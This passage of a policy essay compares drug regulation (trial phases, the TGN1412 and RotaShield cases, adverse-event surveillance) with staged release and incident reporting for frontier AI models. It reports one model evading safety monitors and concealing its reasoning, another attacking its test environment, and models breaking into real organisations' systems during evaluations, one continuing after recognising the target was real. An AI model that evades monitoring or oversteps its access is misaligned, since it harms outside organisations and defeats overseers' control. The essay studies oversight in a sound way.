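Validating a model's score would require the same kind of evidence as validating a drug surrogate. Researchers would take several models with different scores, measure how much each one helps realistic users with a realistic task, and check whether differences in score predict differences in help. They would then test the prediction on a new model. For the most serious harms, researchers would have to use a harmless version of the task in place of the real outcome, because waiting for real attacks would be unethical.

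There appears to be no published study of this kind for OpenAI's Critical level or for Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2. The uplift trial by Hong and colleagues is the closest for biology, but it grouped several models together, so it provides only one data point, and validation requires a trend across several. The result is not very encouraging for written tests, since models that did well on them gave novices no clear advantage on the trial's main outcome.

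A proper study of five models with one shared comparison group would need more than 3,600 people for the groups to be big enough to rule out a doubling of the success rate in that trial. Most of the models would be out of date before the researchers finished. Ziosi and colleagues similarly blame the pace of technical change for the lack of a stable scientific consensus on managing these risks.

Cyber evaluations are easier to validate because models can attempt whole attacks by themselves. Testers could compare scores on practice networks with results against real, well-defended systems, with the owners' consent. The AISI results are only weak evidence that simulations predict real behavior. Mythos 5 behaved worst in both the real incidents and the simulation, but AISI designed the simulation around those incidents, so the agreement is not an independent check.

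### What conditional approval of a model would need

Until someone validates these measures, a regulator that accepts them is in much the same position as the FDA when it accepts a "reasonably likely" surrogate. The regulator could approve a model conditionally, provided it settled three things in advance.

A conditional approval for an AI model would have to state the uncertainty precisely enough for a study to resolve it. A study could test whether skilled attackers with ordinary accounts can get the model to produce working attacks on fully updated software despite its safeguards, whereas "cyber risk" is too vague to test.

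The developer would also need to have a study under way at release, with a deadline and a definition of failure. Failure could mean that testers succeed more than a stated number of times for a given amount of effort. Setting this definition beforehand would leave less room for the kind of argument that kept Ocaliva on the market. The deadline would have to be much shorter than in medicine. AISI was testing a successor to GPT-6 Astra within about three months of Astra's release, so a study that took the median 3.2 years would finish when hardly anyone still used the model.

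Finally, permission should lapse automatically if the study fails or is late. Drug regulators' experience suggests that this condition is the least likely to be enforced, and AI developers would have the same reasons to resist it, because their income would depend on the model and customers would have built products on it. Access should therefore end without the regulator having to prove anything or open a hearing. As in the European system, the developer should have to show that it has met the condition, but permission should not continue during repeated reviews.

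An automatic rule will sometimes penalize a developer whose study is late for innocent reasons. This is easier to accept for AI than in medicine, where a patient may have no other treatment. Most users could go back to the previous model, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch off or restrict the new one within hours. The rule could also cut off only the risky abilities.

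Conditional approval does not work once a developer has published a model's weights, the numerical values that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run it. Other people will have copies that the developer cannot recall, so the model could stay in use after its permission lapsed. The regulator would therefore need the study's result before the developer publishes the weights.

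## Widening access in stages

Conditional approval lets a regulator reverse a mistake. Letting only a few people use the product at first also limits the damage a mistake can do. Drug companies have to do this anyway, because they can learn what a drug does to people only by giving it to people. They start with a few volunteers and enrol more as the results allow. AI developers have begun to do something similar, known as staged release. They first give a model to a few users, or restrict what it will do, and widen access as evidence accumulates.

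### From the first dose to thousands of patients

Before a company can test a new drug on anyone in the United States, it must send FDA an investigational new drug application (IND). According to the AI Now Institute, the application includes the study design, the results of animal tests, the lead investigator's qualifications and an ethics board's approval. Under the federal rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, investigators may not give the drug to people until the application takes effect. This normally happens after 30 days, unless FDA orders a clinical hold, for example because the animal data are too limited to judge the risk. FDA can also order a hold on a trial already under way.

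The starting dose comes from animal data. FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials*, issued in 2005, sets out five steps, illustrated here with a made-up drug:

1. Researchers find the highest dose that does no harm in animals. Suppose this is 50 mg per kilogram of body weight in rats.
2. They convert it to a human dose. Small animals usually tolerate more of a drug per kilogram, so for rats they divide by about 6.2, which gives 8 mg per kilogram.
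3. They do the same for other species and use the one most relevant to humans, or the most sensitive one if nobody knows which is most relevant.
4. They divide by a safety factor, usually 10. The result is 0.8 mg per kilogram, or 48 mg for someone who weighs 60 kg.
5. They consider starting lower if people are likely to respond to a smaller dose.

Only the fifth step depends much on knowing how the drug works.

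Researchers then raise the dose from one small group to the next. Many cancer trials use a rule called 3+3. Three patients take a dose, and if none has a severe reaction, the next three take a higher one. If one patient has a severe reaction, three more take the same dose, and researchers raise it only if all three of them are unharmed. If two or more patients react, the researchers stop raising the dose. When each patient has a probability *p* of reacting, the chance of moving to a higher dose is

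(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³.

Many early cancer drug trials use the "3+3" rule. Three patients receive a dose, and if none has a serious reaction, the next group receives a higher one. If one reacts, three more patients receive the same dose, and the dose rises only if none of them reacts. The chance of raising the dose is 91% if one patient in ten reacts. The rule is crude, because the chance is still 17% if half of them do. It doesn't require a theory of how the drug causes harm, but it does assume that the harm shows up before the next group starts.

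Once researchers have found a tolerable dose, the number of participants grows. eCFR's *Phases of an investigation* describes three phases, which may overlap.

| Phase | Usual number of people | What it should establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 | How the body handles the drug, side effects as the dose rises, and enough else to design Phase 2 |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Early evidence of benefit in patients, and common short-term side effects |
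| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Enough about benefits and risks to weigh them and write the label |

Testing in small groups first limits how many people are injured by a harm that early trials miss. If nobody among 80 people in Phase 1 suffers a particular serious harm, the rule of three implies that it could still affect about one person in 27. At that rate, it would injure about 11 people in a Phase 2 trial of 300, compared with about 112 if the company had gone straight to 3,000 people.

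### When to stop a trial early

The researchers running a large trial normally don't know how each group is doing, because knowing could change how they treat or enrol patients. A data monitoring committee sees the results instead. Its members are usually doctors and at least one statistician, all independent of the company, and they can recommend stopping the trial.

Checking the results repeatedly raises the risk of a false positive. If the committee tests a useless drug five times at the usual 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of at least one false positive. The Haybittle-Peto rule is a simple remedy. Under this rule, the committee stops early only if the difference between the groups exceeds three standard errors, and it uses the ordinary threshold at the end. A standard error measures how much a result would typically vary by chance. Chance alone produces a difference that large about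 0.3% of the time, so four early looks add only about one percentage point to the risk of a false positive.

The heart rhythm trial from the previous section shows how the rule works. When its safety board met, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died (7.7%), as had 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The standard error of the difference is

√[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/730 + 1/725)],

where *p* is the death rate in both groups combined, 5.4%. This comes to 1.2 percentage points. The difference of 4.6 points is therefore about 3.9 standard errors, and the committee should stop the trial. The board had its own statistical boundaries, but this simpler rule would have led to the same decision.

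If half as many patients in each group had died, the difference would have been 2.7 standard errors and the rule would have let the trial continue. That is a lot of evidence to require before protecting people from a drug with no proven benefit, so committees often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit.

### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was an antibody developed by TeGenero, a small German company. It attached to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells. These cells normally need two signals to become active, but the antibody could activate them by itself. In animals, it mainly multiplied regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system, so the company had a plausible reason to hope it would help against rheumatoid arthritis.

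Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram. The first four steps of the FDA's method would have allowed a starting dose of about 1.6 mg per kilogram in humans. The company chose 0.1 mg per kilogram, which looked very cautious.

On 13 March 2006, at a research unit in London's Northwick Park Hospital, six healthy men received the antibody and two received placebo. Staff dosed them about ten minutes apart, so all six had received the antibody before the first became seriously ill. Within about 90 minutes they had headaches, pain and fever as their immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory signalling proteins. All six developed organ failure and went into intensive care. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

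UK investigators found no contamination or dosing error. Later laboratory work suggested that some human memory T cells carry CD28, while the same cells in the monkeys do not. The company had identified the target correctly but misjudged which cells would respond.

A calculation based on the target would have given more warning than the monkeys did. The share of receptors that a drug occupies is roughly

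*C* ÷ (*C* + *K*),

where *C* is the drug's concentration and *K* is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. The starting dose gave a concentration of about 19 nanomoles per litre, and *K* was about 1.9, so the antibody would have occupied about 90% of the receptors from the first dose. A hundredth of the dose would have occupied about 9%.

The European Medicines Agency's 2007 guidance changed how trials of high-risk drugs should begin. Companies should now calculate the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in people, and start there if it is lower than the starting dose based on animal toxicity. They should also dose one volunteer first and wait before dosing the next. If researchers had waited a few hours after giving the first volunteer TGN1412, probably one man would have been injured instead of six. Another company later tested the antibody again, starting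 at a thousandth of the 2006 dose, and the reaction did not recur.

Staggering the first doses does not help if staff keep dosing after a warning sign. In January 2016, a volunteer in Rennes, France, went to hospital after several daily doses of an experimental drug called BIA 10-2474. The next morning, staff gave the other volunteers in his group another dose. The hospitalized man died, and several of the others developed neurological symptoms. The European Medicines Agency revised its guidance in 2017, adding detail on the stopping rules that companies should write into a trial's plan.

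### Restricted distribution after approval

The FDA can also limit who gets a drug after approving it. In 1998 it approved thalidomide, despite the birth defects it had caused, for a painful complication of leprosy. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to register. Women who could become pregnant had to use two forms of contraception and test negative for pregnancy before starting, then take weekly tests for the first month and regular tests after that. Pharmacies could supply only 28 days' worth at a time.

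FDA could justify these limits without knowing how thalidomide damaged the fetus, and researchers did not identify the main protein it acts on until 2010. But doctors knew that the harm was severe, that it happened during a few weeks of early pregnancy, and that avoiding pregnancy would prevent it. Leprosy patients in South America had kept taking the drug under weaker controls, and a study published in 1996 identified 34 children born there with thalidomide injuries after 1965.

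Deciding when to lift a restriction is harder, as clozapine shows. It helps some people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but it can also destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. Several countries restricted or withdrew it after eight patients in Finland died in 1975. The FDA approved it in 1989 on condition that patients had regular blood tests, and pharmacies could not dispense it without the results. In the first five years, about 100,000 US patients took clozapine and 12 died of this side effect, compared with the as many as 149 deaths that earlier experience had suggested.

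This was good evidence for the tests, but it could not show that the programme was safe to end, since all those patients had been in it. FDA needed to know when the harm occurred and how the restrictions affected treatment. Later studies found that the danger peaks in the first months and becomes very small after a year. Doctors and patients also complained that the paperwork kept people off the drug or interrupted their treatment. In November 2024, FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme was no longer necessary, and FDA ended it in 2025. The agency still recommends the blood tests but no longer makes pharmacies check for them. That seems a sensible compromise, though it depends on doctors continuing to order the tests.

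### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all humans. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defence and share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised a public report within 90 days.

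Anthropic said wider release depended on safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these first on a less dangerous model. This is somewhat like starting a medicine at a low dose, since a safeguard failure should do less damage when the model is less dangerous.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It also said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

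That was on 2 June. By 12 June, Anthropic's customers were using Fable 5, a model of similar ability with safeguards for general use. The safeguards may have been ready by then, but *Expanding Project Glasswing* did not include a pass mark that outsiders could have used to check.

The restricted version has continued alongside the general one. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, and everyone else gets Fable, whose safeguards block or limit its performance in risky areas. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

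Access restrictions can fail for AI models, as they can for drugs. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that outsiders got into the restricted model with the help of information from a data breach. Vetting customers does not protect a model from weaknesses at companies that supply those customers or the developer.

### The restricted cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra

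OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but gave only a small group of testers its full cyber abilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers due to follow within days. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the testers included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the companies.

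OpenAI planned to widen access to the cyber functions through Daybreak Blue, its programme for approved defenders. The programme's terms limit users to defensive work on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI told reporters that it would expand access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", meaning that it helped defenders while limiting the potential for misuse.

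The published evidence for the general release came from OpenAI's own tests. In tests of attempts to bypass the models' safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also put both models in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

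These are large improvements, but refusing 91.5% of requests is not enough by itself. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through within eight attempts. OpenAI therefore also relies on classifiers, account checks and monitoring. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers tell it to.

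### How far these steps resemble trial phases

Both releases had some entry criteria. Anthropic's partners had to meet security requirements, and OpenAI's safety framework required stronger safeguards for a model at Astra's level. But in their release announcements, neither company named a measured result that would lead it to expand access further or narrow it again. OpenAI's monitor is useful for stopping a single task that looks unauthorised, but it is not a rule for suspending the whole release. When AISI later reported how often Astra had attempted supply-chain attacks in simulation, there was no published threshold to compare the rate with.

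A developer willing to tolerate one confirmed attack on an outside system per million tasks could, for example, suspend access if it finds one attack within the first 50,000 tasks or four within the first million. If the true rate were one in a million, the first condition would have about a 5% chance of being met and the second about 2%, so false alarms would be fairly rare. A real rule would also have to allow for attacks that the monitor misses.

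Drug trials also separate the people who want the product to succeed from those who judge the interim results. Anthropic and OpenAI each decided for themselves when to widen access. An outside committee that sees the monitoring data could advise them on that decision without revealing the data to competitors.

The first users, power companies and software maintainers, are much less likely than the general public to misuse a hacking tool. If they use it for months without incident, that is evidence that the model is useful and perhaps that it stays within its instructions, but it is little evidence of what criminals would do with it. The clozapine programme had the same limitation, since its patients all had blood tests and so could not provide evidence of what would happen without them. Evidence for a general release therefore has to come mainly from determined attempts to break the safeguards.

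Delaying the wider release of a hacking model can reduce the danger, unlike in a drug trial, because defenders have time to fix flaws before attackers can use them. The number of flaws fixed therefore matters more than the 10,000 found, and Anthropic says that the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing them. Anthropic also expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so waiting for every repair was never realistic.

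The US government has also halted an AI release. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not give specific details of the security concern. Fortune (2026) reports that access to Fable returned about two weeks later, after the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. By contrast, when FDA orders a clinical hold, it must explain its reasons to the company in writing within 30 days, which can help the company fix the problem faster.

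### Tests that reached real systems

These stages all concern access for customers, but an AI model can harm outsiders before any customer uses it. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

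Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains what went wrong. The models had to break into simulated computers and find a hidden piece of text. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company running the test environment. The usual safeguards were off because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them.

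| Model | Runs | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen login details to get further into a security company | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
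| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is reasonable insofar as the models had false information and were doing the kind of task they had been set. But it is a weak excuse for Opus 4.7, which continued in all four runs after recognising that the system was real. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The newest model behaved best, but as Anthropic says, three uncontrolled incidents don't establish a trend.

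The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. If someone had read the log of the first Opus run before starting the others, as drug researchers now wait after dosing a first volunteer before dosing the next, three of the four attacks on that company might not have happened. Anthropic acted quickly once it looked, stopping all its cyber evaluations on the day the review began and notifying the organisations four days later.

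### Permission before the first test

While Mythos Preview was in limited release, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said future models should reach the public once "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to MeriTalk. But the FDA starts controlling a drug before the first volunteer takes it. A check only at public release would have come too late for the three organisations that Anthropic's models attacked.

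Developers also use unreleased models for their own work, often with fewer safeguards and more access to company systems than any customer would get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the main US and European rules, as of January 2026, treat this internal deployment.

- **California and New York.** Both states' laws require large developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use and send regulators confidential summaries every quarter. Some duties apply when a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Regulators get no independent means of checking the summaries.
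- **European Union.** The AI Act probably covers many models that a company puts to its own use. But developers owe the detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results only when they place the model on the market.
- **A proposed US federal law.** The bill would forbid developers to deploy a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. Regulators could request code and model weights, provided they knew whom to ask.

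Kwon and Casper contrast this with medicine, where companies must send the FDA their trial plans before testing begins and report results while it continues. The case for requiring permission is in one way stronger for AI, because the companies that Claude broke into, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, had not agreed to take part.

An equivalent of the IND could require a developer to file a plan before giving a new model access to the internet or to important company systems. The plan would specify how someone will check that a test environment is isolated, who will read the logs, and which findings will stop all runs. Anthropic says checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

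A 30-day wait for each test would probably be unworkable, because developers run thousands of tests and change their models constantly. One filing could instead cover a whole class of tests, much as an IND can cover several phases of a drug's development, and the wait could be a few days. Kwon and Casper point out a problem that is harder to solve, that a model can move gradually from experiment into everyday company use without any clear moment of deployment. Tying the requirement to what the model can access would partly avoid this, since someone has to grant each new kind of access.

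The value of prior permission still depends on the quality of the review behind it. The UK regulator had authorised the TGN1412 trial before the first volunteer received a dose.

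## Finding harms after release

After a medicine goes on sale, regulators look for harms that its trials missed, a process called post-market surveillance. They do this mainly by collecting reports from people who suspect that a drug has hurt someone and by searching medical records for harms that nobody has reported.

### Reports from doctors, patients and companies

The older method is spontaneous reporting. A doctor or patient who suspects that a drug has caused harm can tell the regulator or the manufacturer. In the United States this is mostly voluntary for doctors and patients, but manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. If the event is serious and the label doesn't mention it, the manufacturer must report it within 15 days, even if it thinks the drug didn't cause the event.

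A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. Better reports also give the dose, the dates, the patient's other medicines and illnesses, and what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug. Staff then code the reaction using a standard medical dictionary, so a computer can count different descriptions of the same problem together.

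FDA has been receiving about 6 million reports a year on all the products it regulates, from drugs and vaccines to pet food, and storing them in seven databases. In March 2026 it began merging these into one system that publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) counts 1,765,581 reports to the European database in 2025. These cover about 1.1 million cases, because each update to a case counts as a new report. Patients and consumers in Europe submitted about 6% of the reports themselves.

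Most reactions never reach these databases. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies in which researchers looked intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. Even severe reactions often go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which a patient's skin detaches in sheets, is hard to overlook and often fatal. Yet of 674 episodes in Canada over six years, only 4% reached the national programme, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

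This makes it impossible to calculate how often a drug causes a harm. The rate is

(reports ÷ share of cases reported) ÷ number of users,

and the database supplies only the first of these three numbers. Suppose that it holds 20 reports of liver failure for a drug. In the middle half of the studies in the 2006 review, between 2% and 18% of reactions had been reported, so the true number of cases could easily be anywhere from about 110 to 1,000. If the regulator also knows only that between 100,000 and a million people have taken the drug, the rate could be one in 100 or one in 9,000. Some of the 20 patients may have had liver failure for an unrelated reason, and two of the reports may describe the same patient. FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* warns that reports do not undergo extensive verification and that common products may attract more of them simply because more people use them.

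### The proportional reporting ratio

Reports of harm don't show how many people took a drug, so analysts compare the reports with each other. If an event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug, compared with reports about other drugs, the drug may be causing the event.

Suppose that a database holds 1,000 reports for a drug, 20 of which name liver failure, and 100,000 reports for all other drugs, 500 of which name it. The proportional reporting ratio is

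(20 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (500 ÷ 100,000) = 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4.

The share of reports that involve liver failure is four times as high for this drug as for the other drugs. If the share were the same, this drug would have 5 liver failure reports instead of 20.

Twenty reports are few enough for luck to matter, so analysts also calculate a confidence interval. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error of the ratio is

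√(1/20 − 1/1,000 + 1/500 − 1/100,000) = 0.226,

which gives a 95% interval from about 2.6 to 6.2. A related measure, chi-squared, shows how far the counts are from those expected if the drug and the event were unrelated. Here it is about 41, and chance alone would take it above 4 only about one time in twenty.

Evans, Waller and Davis developed the ratio using British reports in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001). They treated a drug and an event as a possible signal if there were at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. A rule used with the European Medicines Agency's data instead requires at least three reports and a lower confidence limit above 1. The made-up drug passes both tests easily.

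A signal means only that someone should look more closely. Evans and colleagues applied their rule to 15 new drugs and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known reactions, which suggests that the method finds real harms. Another 13% were probably caused by the disease being treated. The remaining 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further work.

European regulators narrow down potential signals in a similar way. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency's staff examined 1,201 potential signals in detail, and its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed ones, some of which came from national regulators. By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led to a recommendation to change a drug's product information. One of these concerned clozapine. European doctors had known for fifty years that the drug affects white blood cells, but the committee was still learning enough about that risk to reconsider the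 precautions.

### How the ratio misleads

The ratio depends on what people choose to report, so publicity can change it even when the harm stays the same. Suppose that the drug in the example does not cause liver failure, and that 5 of its 1,000 reports name it, the same share as for other drugs. A newspaper then runs a story about the drug and liver failure. Liver failure becomes no more common, but doctors now report cases they would otherwise have let pass. The count rises to 20 of 1,015 reports, and the ratio rises from 1 to 3.9.

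Confounding is harder to correct. If doctors mostly prescribe the drug to people who already have liver disease, liver failure will be common among its users whether or not the drug causes it. Comparing the drug with all others, including sleeping pills and eye drops, then makes it look dangerous. It would be fairer to compare it with other treatments for liver disease. If liver failure also makes up 2% of their reports, the ratio falls to 1. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* tested this approach in the European data, calculating each drug's ratio within its own therapeutic area.

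Both problems probably affected the GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity and include semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy). In 2023 the European Medicines Agency investigated reports of suicidal thoughts among people taking them. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* then found disproportionately many such reports for semaglutide in the organization's global database, but acknowledged that the patients might already have been at higher risk. People with obesity are more likely to be depressed, and the US reports contain too little psychiatric history for analysts to adjust for this. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* concludes that the European investigation probably increased the reporting of suicidal thoughts rather than the thoughts themselves.

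In *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks*, Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much publicity and confounding explain an apparent link between semaglutide and panic attacks. They compared semaglutide only with two other diabetes drugs, dulaglutide and empagliflozin, instead of with everything in the database.

The ratio can also hide a real harm. Suppose the made-up drug does cause liver failure but also causes nausea in many people, adding 3,000 reports of nausea to the 1,000 reports already filed. Liver failure would then account for 20 reports in 4,000, or 0.5%, and the ratio would be 1. Many reports about other products can also mask a signal, by raising the share for the comparison group. European analysts have had to assess whether reports about COVID-19 did this.

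### Searching medical records

A regulator that can search medical records can count the users as well as the harms. In 2007 Congress told FDA to build a system for doing this, called Sentinel. Insurers and health systems hold the records and convert them to a common format. When FDA has a question, it sends each of them the same program, and they run it on their own records and return mostly summary totals. FDA gets answers about millions of people without assembling their medical histories in a government database.

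Sentinel helped settle whether GLP-1 drugs increase the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The Medical Letter, a bulletin for prescribers, describes a study of 2,243,138 people who had just started either a GLP-1 drug or an SGLT2 inhibitor, another kind of diabetes drug. Those on GLP-1 drugs were no more likely to harm themselves intentionally than those on SGLT2 inhibitors. FDA also pooled the companies' clinical trials and reviewed published studies. In January 2026, FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning about this risk from the labels of Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound, according to the Sentinel Initiative.

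These records have their own gaps. Many of the diagnoses in them are codes that doctors entered to be paid. If someone has suicidal thoughts and tells nobody, the thoughts won't appear in an insurance claim, so a study of self-harm that uses these records captures injuries better than thoughts. People also change insurers, which makes it difficult to track harms that develop slowly.

The comparison group is a further difficulty, since people who take a drug usually differ from people who don't. Self-controlled designs avoid this by comparing each person with himself at another time. In a study of a vaccine, researchers might choose the seven days after a dose as the risk window and a later 28 days as the control window. They then look only at children who had the harm in one window or the other. If 12 children had it in the first window and 8 in the second, the rate ratio is

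(12 ÷ 7) ÷ (8 ÷ 28) = 6.

Poverty, genes and chronic illness are the same in both windows, so they cannot explain the difference. A baby's age can, because it changes from one window to the next, so researchers have to adjust for it. The design works well for sudden harms after a brief exposure but is nearly useless for a cancer that takes twenty years to develop.

### Looking every week

Surveillance is most useful if analysts check the data often, but frequent checks produce false alarms, as repeated looks at trial results do. Sequential tests solve this by setting one alarm threshold for the whole surveillance period.

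Vaccine researchers often use a version that compares the number of cases so far, *c*, with the number expected without any effect, *μ*. When *c* is larger than *μ*, they calculate

*c* × ln(*c* ÷ *μ*) − (*c* − *μ*).

The test statistic grows as an excess of adverse events becomes harder to attribute to chance. If the analysts plan to stop when the expected number of events reaches 10, an alarm threshold of about 3.5 keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5%, no matter how many times they check the data.

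Suppose analysts expect 2 cases by now. If they have seen 6, the formula gives 2.6 and they continue surveillance. If they have seen 7, it gives 3.8 and they investigate. An analyst who looked only once could have raised the alarm at 6, because the chance of seeing 6 or more cases when 2 are expected is less than 2%. Looking every week therefore means waiting for one more case before raising the alarm, which seems worthwhile.

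The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has used weekly tests of this general kind since the mid-2000s. In one early success, monitoring detected an excess of seizures with fever after a single-injection vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Further study found about one extra seizure for every 2,300 toddlers who got the combined vaccine instead of two separate injections.

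### RotaShield

The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield shows what evidence from before and after release can each contribute. A few children in its trials developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another. These cases did not establish that the vaccine caused the condition, but doctors now knew to look for it. The FDA licensed the vaccine in August 1998 with intussusception listed on the label, and the CDC's advisory committee asked for monitoring of the condition.

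By 7 July 1999 the national reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports of intussusception. Twelve of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Whether that was too many depended on how many cases to expect by chance. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and in an ordinary year about 51 in every 100,000 infants develop the condition. The weeks after vaccination added up to about 28,800 years of infant life, so the expected number was

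28,800 × 51 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 15.

Finding 12 reports when 15 cases were expected was weak evidence of safety, because the 15 was an estimate of all cases and the 12 were only those that someone had reported. Of the 15 infants reported in all, 13 had fallen ill after the first of the three doses, which was unlikely to be chance. Early figures from a Californian health plan and from Minnesota also suggested a real increase, though they were based on only a handful of cases.

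On 16 July the CDC recommended that doctors stop giving the vaccine until more data came in. It had no proof that the vaccine was causing the condition and did not know how it could. By the end of the year the system held roughly 100 confirmed cases, but the announcement had made doctors much more likely to report the condition, so it would have been hard to tell from the reports alone how much of the increase was due to the vaccine.

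Researchers measured the risk by looking for cases whether or not anyone had reported them. Trudy Murphy and colleagues (2001) found 429 infants in 19 states who had been treated for intussusception, then checked when each had received the rotavirus vaccine. Their self-controlled analysis estimated that the condition was 29 times as common as usual between three and 14 days after the first dose. That came to one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. The manufacturer had already withdrawn the vaccine in October 1999.

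RotaShield's failure changed the evidence regulators required from its successors. In the RotaTeq trial, a safety board reviewed each case of intussusception as it occurred, and the company would have continued enrolling infants, up to a total of 100,000, if the results had been unclear. Within 42 days of a dose, there were 6 cases among vaccinated infants and 5 among those given placebo. In the Rotarix trial, there were 6 cases among vaccinated infants and 7 among those given placebo within 31 days of a dose.

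Even these trials were too small to show that the new vaccines carried no risk. The FDA later used Sentinel's vaccine programme to study nearly 1.3 million doses of RotaTeq, and a self-controlled analysis found about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants who received a first dose. At that rate, about half an extra case would be expected among the roughly 30,000 vaccinated infants in the trial.

### Duties to report AI incidents

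Several governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to report such incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

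| | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death and 15 for most other harms |
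| California | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York | Broadly the same incidents as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

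The deadlines for reporting AI incidents are at least as short as the 15 days for a serious drug reaction, but the triggers are much narrower. A drug company must report a serious event even when its product may not have caused it, because the database is meant to reveal patterns that no single report can show. California's law mostly requires reports only after somebody has been hurt. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An attack that a system administrator stopped in time would usually not have to be reported, although a regulator could learn from such near misses with the least harm.

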